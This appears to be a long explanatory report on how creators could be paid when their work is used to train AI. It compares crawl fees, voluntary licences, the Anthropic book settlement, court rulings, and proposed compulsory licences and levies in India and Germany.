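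Google's main crawler is harder to block because it collects pages for ordinary search as well as for AI, so a site that blocks it risks losing readers who arrive through search. Smaller AI companies send sites much less traffic relative to how much they crawl. According to Cloudflare, in July 2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent to a site, and OpenAI's fetched 1,091. Publishers would lose little traffic by blocking those two companies' crawlers, but the companies may have other sources for the same information.

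None of this measures how often crawlers pay when they receive a price. Cloudflare could calculate that rate from its own records by dividing paid requests by all requests that received a price, but it doesn't appear to have published the result.

### Can payment for retrieval replace payment for training?

Suppose a developer pays half a cent to crawl a page about pruning roses, then trains a model on it. A million people later ask the model how to prune roses. If the model answers from what it learned in training, it doesn't retrieve the page, so there is nothing more to charge for and the site earns only the original half cent. If it looks up the page for every question, at a tenth of a cent per retrieval, the developer owes the site $1,000.

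Payment for retrieval therefore works best for material that a model can't have learned already, such as this morning's news, or needs to check, such as current prices. It works badly for an old textbook, a novel or a forum where programmers once answered each other's questions, because the model may have learned a great deal from such works but may rarely need to fetch them.

Most crawling is for training. On Cloudflare's network in June 2026, training crawlers accounted for nearly five times as much traffic as search bots, according to PPC Land. A site using Pay Per Crawl can charge for a training crawl if the developer agrees to pay. Pay Per Use earns the site nothing from that crawl unless an AI service later reports using the page. Neither system covers pages that a developer collected before the charges began or downloaded from someone else's archive.

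The company that pays for retrieval may not have trained the model. A search company can rent a model from another developer and pay publishers whenever it retrieves their articles. The developer that trained the model on those articles would owe nothing under this arrangement.

Buyers increasingly want content for retrieval. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is fading from them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) argues that AI companies should pay for the whole library behind their answers, not only the pieces that appear in them. An archive can be valuable to a search service because it might answer a future question, just as a radio station values songs it hasn't played yet.

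Retrieval counts could still help with training payments if a developer agreed to pay a separate training fee and split it among sites in proportion to those counts. Music societies do something similar when they use radio plays to divide the fees that bars pay. If the fee were $1 million, and the developer's chatbot retrieved a news site 90,000 times and a programming forum 10,000 times, the news site would get $900,000 and the forum $100,000. This would take little work to calculate, and it might be fairer than giving each site half.

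But suppose the next model learns the forum's answers so well that it retrieves the forum only 1,000 times, while the news site's count stays the same. The forum's payment would fall to about $11,000, and it would be underpaid because training on its answers had worked. Radio plays are a poor guide to what a particular bar played, but that error doesn't grow when the bar's customers learn the songs.

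## What do voluntary training licences pay, and to whom?

Retrieval fees don't cover most of what a model learns in training, so contributors who want to be paid for training depend mainly on separate licences. An AI company usually buys these from whoever controls a large collection, such as a picture agency, a record label or a collecting society. The seller decides how much to pass on to the people who made the work, and few sellers publish the amount.

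### A fee for a whole catalogue

Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, began looking for new uses for its collection in 2021 and now licenses pictures for AI training to companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple. The deals reportedly started at $25 million to $50 million each, and most of the buyers later expanded them, according to *Shutterstock made AI-training deals with everyone, apparently*, a Verge post about a Reuters report.

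Shutterstock pays its contributors an average of 20% of the revenue from data licences, through its Contributor Fund. Each contributor's share is proportional to how much of their content and metadata, such as captions, went into the collections sold. At that rate, a $25 million deal for 500 million images would bring contributors $5 million, or one cent per image.

Actual payments seem to have been about that small. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports a survey of contributors by the photographer Kneschke. The median payment was $0.0069 per image and the median portfolio had 2,112 images, which comes to about $15. The highest rate any respondent received was $0.0378 per image, or about $56 for 1,480 images. Respondents may not be typical, and a 2023 survey could miss much of the money from later deals.

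Newspapers and book publishers also sell fixed-fee licences. A newspaper usually owns what its staff write, so it can keep the whole fee unless a contract or union agreement requires it to share.

Adobe trains its own image and video generator, Firefly, on pictures that people sell through Adobe Stock, so there is no outside buyer. It has paid contributors a yearly bonus for four years. According to Adobe, the September 2026 bonus depended on how many of a contributor's items it had considered for training over 12 months and how many ordinary licences those items had sold in that time. Sales serve as a proxy for an item's value in training, much as radio plays serve as a proxy for the music played in bars. A photograph that nobody buys might be as useful for training as a popular one, but sales are easy to count and harder to inflate than uploads.

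Adobe says its existing terms with contributors already allowed the training, so it treats the bonus as an extra rather than as payment for permission. It sets the amount at its own discretion, offers contributors no way to opt out and won't discuss future bonuses.

Adobe normally requires a minimum balance of $25 for a payout, but it lowered the minimum to $1 for three months for people who received the bonus. This suggests many bonuses were small. At Shutterstock's median rate, a photographer would need about 3,600 images to earn $25 and 145 to earn $1.

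### Collective licences for AI music

The Swedish society STIM launched a collective AI licence in September 2025, which songwriters can choose to join. Simon Gozzi of STIM told Euronews (2025) that AI companies would pay a mix of licence fees and shares of revenue, and that artists would also receive an "upfront value" when a company trained on their work. Each rights holder's share of the licence fee depends partly on how many of their works the developer uses.

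This design combines a lump sum with a royalty, so contributors get something even if the AI service fails and more if it succeeds. But the fee, the percentages and any payments made are not public. STIM started with two start-ups and what it called "a deliberately limited repertoire", according to Music Business Worldwide. The first was Songfox, a Stockholm company whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*. CISAC, the international body for societies like STIM, projects that AI music could approach $17 billion a year by 2028. Its members would collect many of the licence fees, and the forecast doesn't show how much of the money would go to licences.

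Developers must build in Sureel's attribution technology during training, so the licence can't easily cover models that are already trained, which are the ones many songwriters most want payment for.

GEMA has its own licence model for AI music, under which an AI company would pay a share of its revenue. Suno, one of the largest AI music generators, trained without a GEMA licence, and GEMA is suing it. Copying societies, which license photocopying for authors and publishers, have also begun extending their licences to AI uses of text.

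In Canada, SOCAN's partnership with Musical AI is at an earlier stage. Hypebot reports that the two organisations have agreed to explore tools that could let members allow or refuse particular AI uses. SOCAN hasn't announced a rate, a base for the fee or a minimum.

Before the agreement leads to any payment, enough members must opt in to make the catalogue attractive, and an AI company must agree to buy a licence. Musical AI must then estimate which works influenced each generated song, and SOCAN must turn those estimates into royalties. Asking for consent gives songwriters a choice, but it also means the licence covers fewer works than a radio station's blanket licence. An AI company that licensed only the works of members who opted in would still have to keep everyone else's work out of its training data.

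Musical AI scores recordings and compositions separately, but SOCAN pays its members for compositions, so someone must decide how to divide an AI company's money between the two. If recordings get 80 cents of each dollar, a composition credited with 5% of the influence earns one cent. If the split is equal, it earns 2.5 cents. The split could matter more to a songwriter than any improvement in attribution. IMPEL and IMPF, which represent independent music publishers, declared in September 2026 that AI licences should normally value the song at least as highly as the recording. They called this principle non-negotiable (Schlinger, 2026, *IMPEL und IMPF machen sich für Gleichberechtigung bei KI-Vergütung stark*).

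### What Symphonic's artists agree to

Independent musicians often reach streaming services through a distributor, a company that uploads their recordings and collects the money. Some distributors now also sell training licences. In June 2026, Symphonic introduced an option that lets it offer enrolled artists' music to AI companies and negotiate for them (Symphonic, 2026). Enrolling does not guarantee that a buyer will choose the music or that it will earn anything.

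Under the general terms reported in Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026), artists receive 80% of the net revenue that Symphonic collects, and Symphonic keeps 20%. There is no guaranteed minimum.

Symphonic pays artists 80% of net licence revenue, meaning the money that reaches Symphonic. If an AI company pays $100,000 through a marketplace that keeps 30%, Symphonic receives $70,000 and artists get $56,000. If the licence covers 20,000 recordings equally, each earns $2.80. When a label holds the account, the $2.80 goes to the label first.

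Enrolment covers an artist's entire Symphonic account, so artists can't offer old demos and hold back a new album. They also can't freely leave and rejoin during their distribution agreement. Licences that Symphonic has already granted may continue after an artist leaves, and nobody can simply remove a recording from a model that has trained on it. Artists therefore make a partly permanent decision before knowing who will buy the music or for how much.

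Hypebot points out that artists who use samples, rented beats or outside collaborators may need further permission before they can license a track for training. Symphonic can leave such tracks out of a deal, but someone has to identify them first.

In November 2026, Symphonic signed a licence with Sonilo, a start-up that generates soundtracks for videos. Neither company has disclosed the price or how many artists enrolled, and the terms may differ from those of the general programme. Sonilo has raised $11 million, most of which it will presumably spend on things other than licences. Even if it spent the full amount on licences for 100,000 recordings, artists would get an average of $88 per recording after Symphonic's cut.

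Symphonic Distribution's July 2026 agreement with Sureel AI is closer to payment per use, because the companies promised to tie payments to "measurable contribution". Making Scene's *AI Training Royalties Are Coming*, written for independent musicians, objects that the announcement names no AI developers and gives no payment rate or revenue percentage. The accuracy of Sureel's measurements won't affect what artists earn unless a developer buys a licence.

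Other sellers show that some of Symphonic's terms aren't technically necessary. Ditto Music's *AI music licensing program* lets artists enrol individual releases and leave at any time, though leaving doesn't undo past training. Its partners include Meta, ElevenLabs and Udio, and it publishes no rate. SourceAudio, a marketplace that Symphonic's artists can also join, shows rights holders the main terms of each deal before they decide. That gives them much more information but requires them to make more decisions, which Szabo would have counted as a drawback.

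*SourceAudio Establishes the First Scalable, Fully Cleared AI Music Dataset Licensing Marketplace*, a press release carried in Journal of Cyber Policy, puts new annual revenue for participating artists and publishers at over $1.35 million from deals in May 2025 alone. SourceAudio has also published a larger figure of nearly $10 million, but according to *SourceAudio AI Dataset Licensing* this describes signed contracts, so it doesn't show how much artists have received.

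### The record labels' deals

The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the AI music generators Suno and Udio in 2024 for training on their recordings. By July 2026, Warner had settled with both and Universal with Udio, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). In September, Suno announced a new model that it says uses only licensed data (Schwarzkopp, *Suno launcht neues Modell mit lizenzierten Daten*, 2026).

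Universal's agreement with Udio provides for a subscription service where customers can remix and combine recordings. Artists must give permission before their recordings appear there. Those who do will receive one payment for training and further payments when customers use their music. The companies haven't disclosed the amounts. In *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, the law firm Manatt expects the licences to generate income for Universal's artists and songwriters.

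Session musicians, who play on recordings without being the named artist, have a weaker position. Their American union, the AFM, is suing Universal, Warner and Warner's label Atlantic. Hypebot's *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (2026) explains that the union's contract requires notice and negotiated payment when a label licenses a recording for a "new use". The union argues that AI training is such a use, and that the labels licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without telling or paying the musicians. The labels reply that the contract sets no pay scale for AI, so the two sides should settle this in contract talks, not in court.

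The labels' argument explains why no formula exists, but the lack of a formula doesn't mean that the musicians are owed nothing. Hypebot reports that the labels received shares in AI companies as well as fees. Shares would be difficult to divide among musicians because they don't belong to any particular recording. By contrast, the law sends 5% of what SoundExchange collects from online radio directly to funds for session musicians and singers.

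| Arrangement | Who pays | What decides a contributor's share | Guaranteed minimum | Published payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's fund | AI companies | Amount of content in the collections sold | None known | A 2023 survey found about 0.7 cents per image |
| Adobe's Firefly bonus | Adobe | Items considered for training and their ordinary sales | None | None |
| STIM's licence | AI music companies | Works used for training, then attribution | Undisclosed | None |
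| SOCAN and Musical AI | Nobody yet | Attribution, if SOCAN adopts it | None yet | None |
| Symphonic's general programme | AI companies | Artists get 80% of net revenue from licences that include their music | None | None |
| Universal and Udio | Udio | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |

### What Anthropic paid for pirated books

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers is much better documented than any of these licences, because a court had to approve it. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. The settlement covers 482,460 of them, and owners had claimed 440,490 (91.3%) by April 2026, according to the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

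The court estimated the settlement payment at about $3,000 per book. After it cut the lawyers' fees to $101.6 million, the novelist Courtney Milan recalculated the payment at $3,127 per book, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). She divided the money left after fees, expenses and a reserve for running the process, about $1.378 billion, by 440,490 books.

The author and publisher normally get half each if the publisher still holds the rights to the book. An author whose rights have reverted gets the full payment. For textbooks and other educational works, the split depends on the owners' contracts. Bloomsbury has 14,087 books on the list and can expect about $21 million, at $1,500 each. Writer Beware quotes authors who thought publishers deserved much less. One reader replied that half was far more than an ordinary book royalty, and that publishers had helped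 the administrator find authors.

The administrator planned to send the first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of November 23, 2026. That came to roughly $2,204 per book, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Anthropic's stock market listing brought forward its deadline for paying the rest.

Problems arose even with good records. *Anthropic Settlement* (Powers, 2026) describes seven books that the administrator still listed as disputed after author and publisher had agreed on how to split the money. Only books with a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration qualified. One author told Writer Beware that a publisher's failure to register three books had cost the author $4,500, and that the publisher would still take half of the money for two others.

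Anthropic bought no licence with the $3,000, so it is not the market price for training on a book. Authors gave up claims over past downloading, copying and training, but kept any claims about what Claude produces and about anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. It told the court that neither pirate library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially.

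The amount reflects the legal risk of piracy more than a book's value in training a model. American law sets minimum damages of $750 per work for ordinary infringement, and the settlement pays four times that. Damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000, so both sides had reason to avoid a trial. The payment is the same for a short novel and a thousand-page history, and it doesn't depend on how often anyone uses Claude. A company that bought its books legally would face a much smaller risk and might offer far less. It could also pay more, because the settlement sets no ceiling on later claims (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026).

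The settlement does show what it can cost to find owners and pay them. The administrator wrote to nearly 595,000 people and expected to spend about $15 million, or $34 per claimed book, which is about 1% of a $3,127 payment. If each book had earned $5, the same expense would have been nearly seven times the payment.

### How small is one contributor's share?

Suppose an AI company has revenue of $10 billion a year and puts 5% of it into a pool for contributors. With *R* for revenue, *s* for the pool's share and *N* for the number of works, the average payment per work is

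*s* × *R* / *N*.

With 100 million works, that is 0.05 × $10 billion / 100 million = $5 a year.

In 2025 the MLC spent about 84 cents for each song in its database, which gives a rough idea of what it costs to keep track of so many works. A pool for AI training might spend less per work, because some of those costs wouldn't grow with the number of works, or it might spend more, because most web pages have less ownership information than songs do.

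| Number of works | Average payment per year | After costs of 84 cents per work |
|---|---|---|
| 440,490 (books claimed in the Anthropic settlement) | $1,135 | $1,134 |
| 10 million | $50 | $49.16 |
| 100 million | $5 | $4.16 |
| 1 billion | 50 cents | A loss of 34 cents |
| 38.7 billion (web documents left after Olmo 3's first filters) | 1.3 cents | A loss of 83 cents |

Administration would use up the $500 million pool at about 590 million works if it cost 84 cents per work, or at about 15 million if it cost $34, as in the Anthropic settlement.

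These figures are averages, but payments based on use are usually very unequal. Suppose 1% of 100 million works earn half the pool. Those million works get $250 each, and the other 99 million get $2.53 each. If the top 1% earn 90% instead, they get $450 each and the rest get 51 cents each. Administering the less popular works would then cost about $84 million, while their owners would receive $50 million in total.

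Many people own more than one work, so the pool can save on transfers by combining each person's payments. A blogger with 200 posts at 51 cents each is owed about $101, which easily justifies a bank transfer, but someone who wrote one forum post is owed only 51 cents. The pool also still has to find out who owns each post.

The pool could set a minimum, as Spotify does, and pay nothing for works that earn less than $1. In the unequal example, this would save most of the $84 million, but 99% of the works would earn nothing. Their $50 million share would presumably go to the owners of the million most popular works, adding $50 per work.

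Raising the percentage helps only to a limited extent, because the company would have to give up its entire revenue to pay an average of $100 for each of 100 million works. Payments can be large only if they cover fewer works or many AI companies contribute. Twenty companies of this size would raise the average to $100 per work, but few AI companies are that large.

### Do the people who made the work get the money?

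A payment shrinks each time another party takes a share. If a publisher takes half of the $5 and two authors split the rest equally, each author gets $1.25. Contributors may get nothing when a platform's terms let it sell what they post, or when an employer owns their work.

In June 2026, a large coalition of groups representing artists, songwriters and their managers published an open letter about consent in AI deals. Hypebot's *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (2026) describes two of their complaints. Some labels and publishers have written to artists saying that their work will be available for AI uses unless they object. Others put broad AI clauses into new contracts and refuse to negotiate over them. The coalition wants artists to give specific consent and each deal to state the percentages that go to the creator, the label and the AI company.

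The demand for percentages seems easy to meet. Companies often have good reasons to hide a price from competitors, but a label could reveal that it passes on 40% of AI income without revealing what Udio paid. Specific consent is harder to get, because a label with hundreds of thousands of recordings would need answers from many artists, and some would never reply. Symphonic and Ditto ask artists to opt in, so it can be done, although the catalogues they license may be less complete as a result.

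Intermediaries have a reasonable case for charging a fee. Few independent musicians could sell a training licence to Meta by themselves, and Symphonic's 20% might be a good price for access to buyers. Dividing the money also costs something, whoever does it. But none of this explains why artists shouldn't know what the fee is.

For AI companies, a licence offers legal safety and a known cost. The law firm CMS describes the newer music deals as a way to handle consent and payment without first settling whether training infringes copyright. AI companies can argue that no single track matters much to a model, so a developer that finds one catalogue too expensive can train on another. This is a strong argument for a low price per track but a weaker one for a low price per catalogue, because each catalogue a developer gives up leaves it with fewer alternatives.

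Contributors and their advisers disagree about whether a fixed fee is good enough. Venable argues that one-time buyouts can't remain the default for AI music, and that payments should grow as services do. That would help artists if a small start-up became a large company. But if a start-up with $1 million in revenue split 10% of it equally among the owners of 100,000 tracks, each track would earn $1 a year. An upfront fee of $5 would be worth more unless the company grew or lasted more than five years. An artist who can't see the company's revenue or the distributor's accounts has no good way to choose between a fixed fee and a share of revenue.

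## Could a compulsory licence or levy replace individual prices?

An AI company has little reason to buy a training licence if the law lets it train for free. Governments could make every AI company pay an official rate, and India and Germany have considered versions of this. For now, the value of a licence depends largely on the courts, which disagree about whether companies can legally train without one.

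### Do AI companies need permission to train?

American judges apply copyright law's fair use exception case by case, weighing factors such as why someone copied a work and whether the copying hurts the market for it. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use. William Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training but against it on its library of pirated books, which led to the $1.5 billion settlement. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that AI-generated books would hurt their sales, but he thought training without permission would often be illegal.

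Neither judge counted lost training fees as harm to the authors, who could lose those fees only if they had a right to charge them. The U.S. Copyright Office disagreed in its 2025 study, arguing that unlicensed training is harder to justify where a company could have bought a licence. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so whether training generative AI is fair use remains open.

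A court in Munich has been stricter. European Union law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner objects. In November 2025, the court ruled that this exception didn't cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and reproduced, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

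The same court ruled for GEMA against Suno in 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes four infringements of six sample songs: copying them for training in the United States, storing them in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and generating outputs that reproduced them. The judges devoted 30 pages to American fair use and found that no exception applied. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions. The court ordered Suno to disclose its revenue so that it could set damages later. Suno disputes the ruling.

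In India, the news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its articles until the end of their trial. Justice Amit Bansal refused on July 24, 2026. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Bansal provisionally found that OpenAI's training was "fair dealing", a narrower Indian relative of fair use. Bansal also thought building a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources. This is an early ruling on the facts of one case, and Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warns developers against reading too much into it.

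### How the right to refuse affects the price

Suppose a developer would earn $100,000 more by training on a photo archive, and the archive expects to lose $20,000 in sales as a result. If the developer needs permission, the two sides could agree on any price between those figures, but otherwise the developer can train for free.

Uncertainty about the law leads to prices in between. A developer that sees a 30% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $200,000 should be willing to pay up to $60,000 to avoid the risk. The Munich ruling raises that figure for developers that sell in Germany, and the Delhi order lowers it for those in India.

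The right to refuse is worth much less to someone who owns a single work. Sy Damle, a former U.S. Copyright Office official, told Congress in 2023 that no individual owner could demand more than a nominal payment, because the supply of training data is practically unlimited. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), an Indian government working paper, cites this testimony and also considers the opposite problem, in which owners hold out for too much. If 20 archives are each essential to a model that would earn $10 million, and each demands $1 million, the developer will abandon the model even though everyone could have gained from it.

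A compulsory licence deals with both problems by setting one official price that owners can't refuse. A levy doesn't involve permission, so a government could impose one even where training is already legal.

### India's licence for everything

In 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) formed a committee on AI and copyright, which consulted the technology and content industries. Most technology companies wanted to train without paying, while the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licensing. A majority of the committee rejected both proposals.

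Under its proposal, developers could train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and no owner could opt out. Developers would still have to pay for access to paywalled articles, but they wouldn't need separate permission to train on them. They would owe no royalties during training, but once they began making money from a system, they would owe a percentage of its gross global revenue every year. Developers already selling models trained on copyrighted work would have to pay too.

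A government-appointed committee would set the percentage and review it every three years, and courts could overrule it. DPIIT proposed no figure but mentioned an earlier case in which Indian FM stations had to pay 2% of their advertising revenue for music. DPIIT rejected payment per use because nobody can track uses of a work inside a model, and it doubted that the Shapley value could capture the complex interactions within a neural network.

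The money would go to a new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Each developer would give CRCAT a short description of the types, sources and subjects of its training data. CRCAT would use these descriptions to divide the royalties among classes of work, such as text, music and film, and would pay each class's share to a single society. Each society would then pay the owners of works registered with it, whether or not they were members.

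Suppose an AI system earns $1 billion, the rate is 1% and 60% of the training data is text. The developer pays $10 million, of which $6 million goes to the society for text. If owners have registered two million texts and the society divides the money equally, each text earns $3.

The society could instead pay more for works with a higher market value. DPIIT gives an example that scores works on web traffic, past licences, citations, awards and social media attention, then divides the money among three tiers. If 1% of the two million texts are in the top tier, 9% in the middle and 90% at the bottom, the payments would be:

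| Tier | Share of the money | Number of texts | Payment per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value | 60% | 20,000 | $180 |
| Medium value | 30% | 180,000 | $10 |
| Low value | 10% | 1,800,000 | 33 cents |

Neither method checks whether a developer trained on a particular work, because developers would not have to list individual works. A registered novel that no developer had copied could earn as much as one in every training collection, as long as it existed at the time of training. An unregistered novel would earn nothing, however many developers used it. Equal division also rewards registering work in small pieces. A poet who registered 100 poems would get $300, while a novelist who registered one book would get $3.

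Some kinds of creators have no society to represent them. CRCAT would keep their money for three years in case they formed one, then move it to a welfare fund for things like workshops and shared studios. This would at least benefit the same group of creators, whereas the MLC's leftover royalties go to owners it has already found.

Developers would pay less if part of their training data was their own. If 40% of it was, the royalty would fall by 40%. Unless the rules prevented it, a developer might therefore generate large amounts of text with an older model and count that as its own data.

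### Objections to the Indian plan

Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted companies to be free to mine any work they could lawfully access, including for commercial purposes. Under its proposal, owners of public web pages could opt out with a machine-readable signal, and owners of other material could restrict mining by contract.

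The committee's majority replied that this would mostly help large companies. Many small creators wouldn't know how to opt out, and those who did couldn't check whether developers had respected their choice unless the developers disclosed their training data in detail. An opt-out signal can also disappear when someone copies the work to another site. These are good objections to relying on opt-outs alone, but the committee's plan gives small creators no way to refuse.

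Ambika Aggarwal argues in *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* that the only way to avoid the licence would be to go offline, according to Takshashila's *Policy Advisory*. Aggarwal also thinks the licence could override the wishes of people who deliberately share their work for free, such as under a Creative Commons licence. The research group Open Future objects that only rights holders would be paid. Its *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) argues that AI's effects on the people and institutions that produce information go well beyond copyright.

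Takshashila, an Indian policy research institution, doubts that a government body can find the right price. Owners would have to accept whatever CRCAT paid, whereas competing data cooperatives could try to get them better offers. Takshashila also worries that the money wouldn't reach creators, and cites an Indian labour welfare fund where officials had collected but not paid out 5,200 crore rupees (52 billion). It quotes Rahul Matthan, who expects much of the licence revenue to end up in a "black box" and eventually go to established artists.

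Takshashila is also concerned that AI companies might leave India rather than pay a share of their global revenue. It says platforms blocked news in Canada after a law required them to pay publishers, but only Meta did, and Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. A stronger objection to charging a share of global revenue is that other countries might do the same. If 20 countries each took 1%, a developer would owe a fifth of its global revenue. Charging a share of only the revenue earned in India would avoid this.

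Economists disagree about whether developers should have to pay at all. DPIIT cites a paper from the think tank Bruegel, which argues that payments for training would be a windfall because creators would have made the works anyway. A study commissioned by the recording industry argues instead that AI music can replace the human music it learned from, and that developers will need new work. The Bruegel argument is more persuasive for old works than for new ones, because payment cannot encourage the creation of works that already exist.

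A study for the European Parliament, which DPIIT also cites, recommends an official licence at the lowest rate that keeps creators producing enough new work. That rate could be much lower than one meant to compensate creators for past use.

The plan has made little visible progress. DPIIT extended its consultation to February 6, 2026, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). The committee had also promised a second paper, on copyright in AI outputs, by that month. It still hadn't prepared one in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The Delhi order has since made the licence less attractive to developers. DPIIT offered them legal certainty in return for royalties, but they may already be able to train without paying if the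 order's reasoning stands.

### Germany would charge for competing outputs

Germany's governing parties agreed that authors must receive fair payment when AI developers need their works. In November 2025 the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, told a conference held by the authors' group Initiative Urheberrecht that Germany would need to discuss legal changes if the licensing market didn't pick up. But *Policy Paper Update on AI and Copyright* (2026), from the German technology industry association Bitkom, argued in July that the parties' agreement didn't require any new levy.

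A year later, the government proposed a new right to payment. *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that AI providers would pay when their systems generate content that competes with human work. Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to owners who let AI companies train on their work for free. Owners who opted out of training could still negotiate their own licences, as Universal and Warner have.

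A provider couldn't avoid a charge on outputs by training its model abroad, and nobody would have to prove that the model had used a particular song. But someone would have to decide which outputs compete with human work. A generated soundtrack for an advertisement probably replaces a composer, while a silly song for a friend's birthday probably doesn't. Judging millions of songs one by one would be expensive, so a workable version might charge a share of revenue instead and assume that a certain fraction of outputs compete.

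The proposal would also let each owner opt out. Suppose the societies paid €2 a year for each recording. A label with 100,000 recordings would get €200,000 by staying in, so it should opt out only if it expects a better deal elsewhere. A musician with ten recordings would get €20 and probably couldn't negotiate anything better. A musician who opted out would receive nothing, and AI-generated music would still compete with the recordings.

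Germany made this proposal in a European Union consultation on copyright, so it is not yet a bill. The European Parliament had called for greater transparency and fair payment in March 2026, and eight member countries supported fair payment, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*. The European Commission plans to publish a strategy on AI and creative content in the first quarter of 2027. Germany and 14 other countries have asked the Commission to propose a copyright law soon.

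Germany also wants providers to prove that they follow EU copyright law wherever they train their models, and wants copyright owners to be able to check whether providers respect their opt-outs. But it warned that new rules could make AI models more expensive or harder to get in Europe.

Rights holders have different complaints about the present system. In its submission to the Commission, Initiative Urheberrecht argues that EU law gives authors neither real control over AI's use of their work nor fair pay for it. Corint Media, which represents broadcasters and publishers, is wary of collective licences that cover a company's work unless the company objects, because its members prefer to decide for themselves how to sell their content. That preference makes sense for a large publisher, but thousands of freelance illustrators can't each manage their own licensing.

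### The precedent of private copying

The closest precedent is the levy on blank tapes and copying equipment, which governments introduced because nobody could count the copies people made at home. Manufacturers and importers pay it and usually pass the cost on to buyers.

Levies vary widely between countries. In Germany, the levy on a consumer's smartphone has been €6.25, while France has charged €14 for one with more than 64 gigabytes of storage. The United States' Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 instead set percentage levies of 2% on digital audio recorders and 3% on blank digital media.

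These levies can raise substantial sums, but some of the money doesn't go directly to the people whose work was copied. France has recently collected roughly €250 million to €300 million a year. French law sets aside a quarter of that, plus any money whose owners the societies can't find, for cultural projects such as festivals and training. If France collected €280 million, at least €70 million would go to these projects. Austria has spent half of its levy on social and cultural programmes. The EU's highest court allowed this in 2013, as long as the programmes benefit the people entitled to the money.

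Levies can also stop working when technology changes. Canada charges 29 cents for a blank CD but nothing for a phone. Its collections fell from about C$38 million in 2004 to about C$1.1 million in 2020, although people hadn't stopped copying music. The American levy also missed much of the market. It didn't cover ordinary computers, and a court ruled in 1999 that it didn't cover an early portable MP3 player either. An AI levy that named chatbots could miss whatever replaces them. A levy on a share of revenue would adapt better, but companies that build AI into other products could argue over how much of their revenue comes from AI.

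A levy also charges people who don't copy anything. In 2010, the EU's highest court ruled that countries can't impose private copying levies indiscriminately on equipment bought for business use, so some buyers need exemptions or refunds. Germany's justice ministry has been consulting on reforms to the country's levies, and Bitkom's *BMJV-Forschungsvorhaben* is the technology industry's response. An AI levy would raise similar disputes over systems that write software or analyse medical scans, which hardly compete with songs or novels.

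### What a single rate saves and what it gives up

| Scheme | Can an owner refuse? | Who sets the price? | Who gets paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Yes, if the law requires permission | Buyer and seller | Owners who find a buyer |
| Nasscom's exception | Yes, by opting out | Buyer and seller | Owners who opt out and find a buyer |
| India's compulsory licence | No | A government committee | Owners of registered works |
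| Germany's proposal | Yes, by opting out | Not yet settled | Owners who don't opt out |
| Private copying levy | No | Law, officials or negotiation | Owners and, in some countries, cultural programmes |

The strongest reason for a single rate is that most works are worth too little to negotiate over. If a licence for a short story is worth $5 a year and negotiating it costs $50, the writer and the developer won't make a deal even if both would like one. A single rate removes that expense, along with the need to measure influence or count uses.

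A compulsory licence or levy would still involve the cost of finding owners and keeping records. The MLC spends 84 cents per work. At that rate, the $3 payment in the Indian example would leave $2.16, but the 33-cent payment for a low-value text would not cover the administrative cost. India would save some money by making owners register themselves, though creators who don't know about the scheme would get nothing.

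A compulsory licence also weakens the evidence used to set its rate. Judges who set music royalties often look at prices from voluntary deals, but under a compulsory licence a developer has no reason to pay more than the official rate, so later deals are weak evidence of what the works are worth. Germany's proposal would preserve better evidence, because owners who opt out could still refuse a bad offer. Their prices might be a poor guide to what other owners' works are worth, since the owners with the most valuable catalogues have the most reason to negotiate alone.

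Creators also learn little about demand from a single price. If every registered text earns $3, a writer can't tell whether developers want more local reporting or more poetry. Tiers based on web traffic would have the same weakness as Adobe's sales-based bonus, since popular works aren't necessarily the most useful for training.

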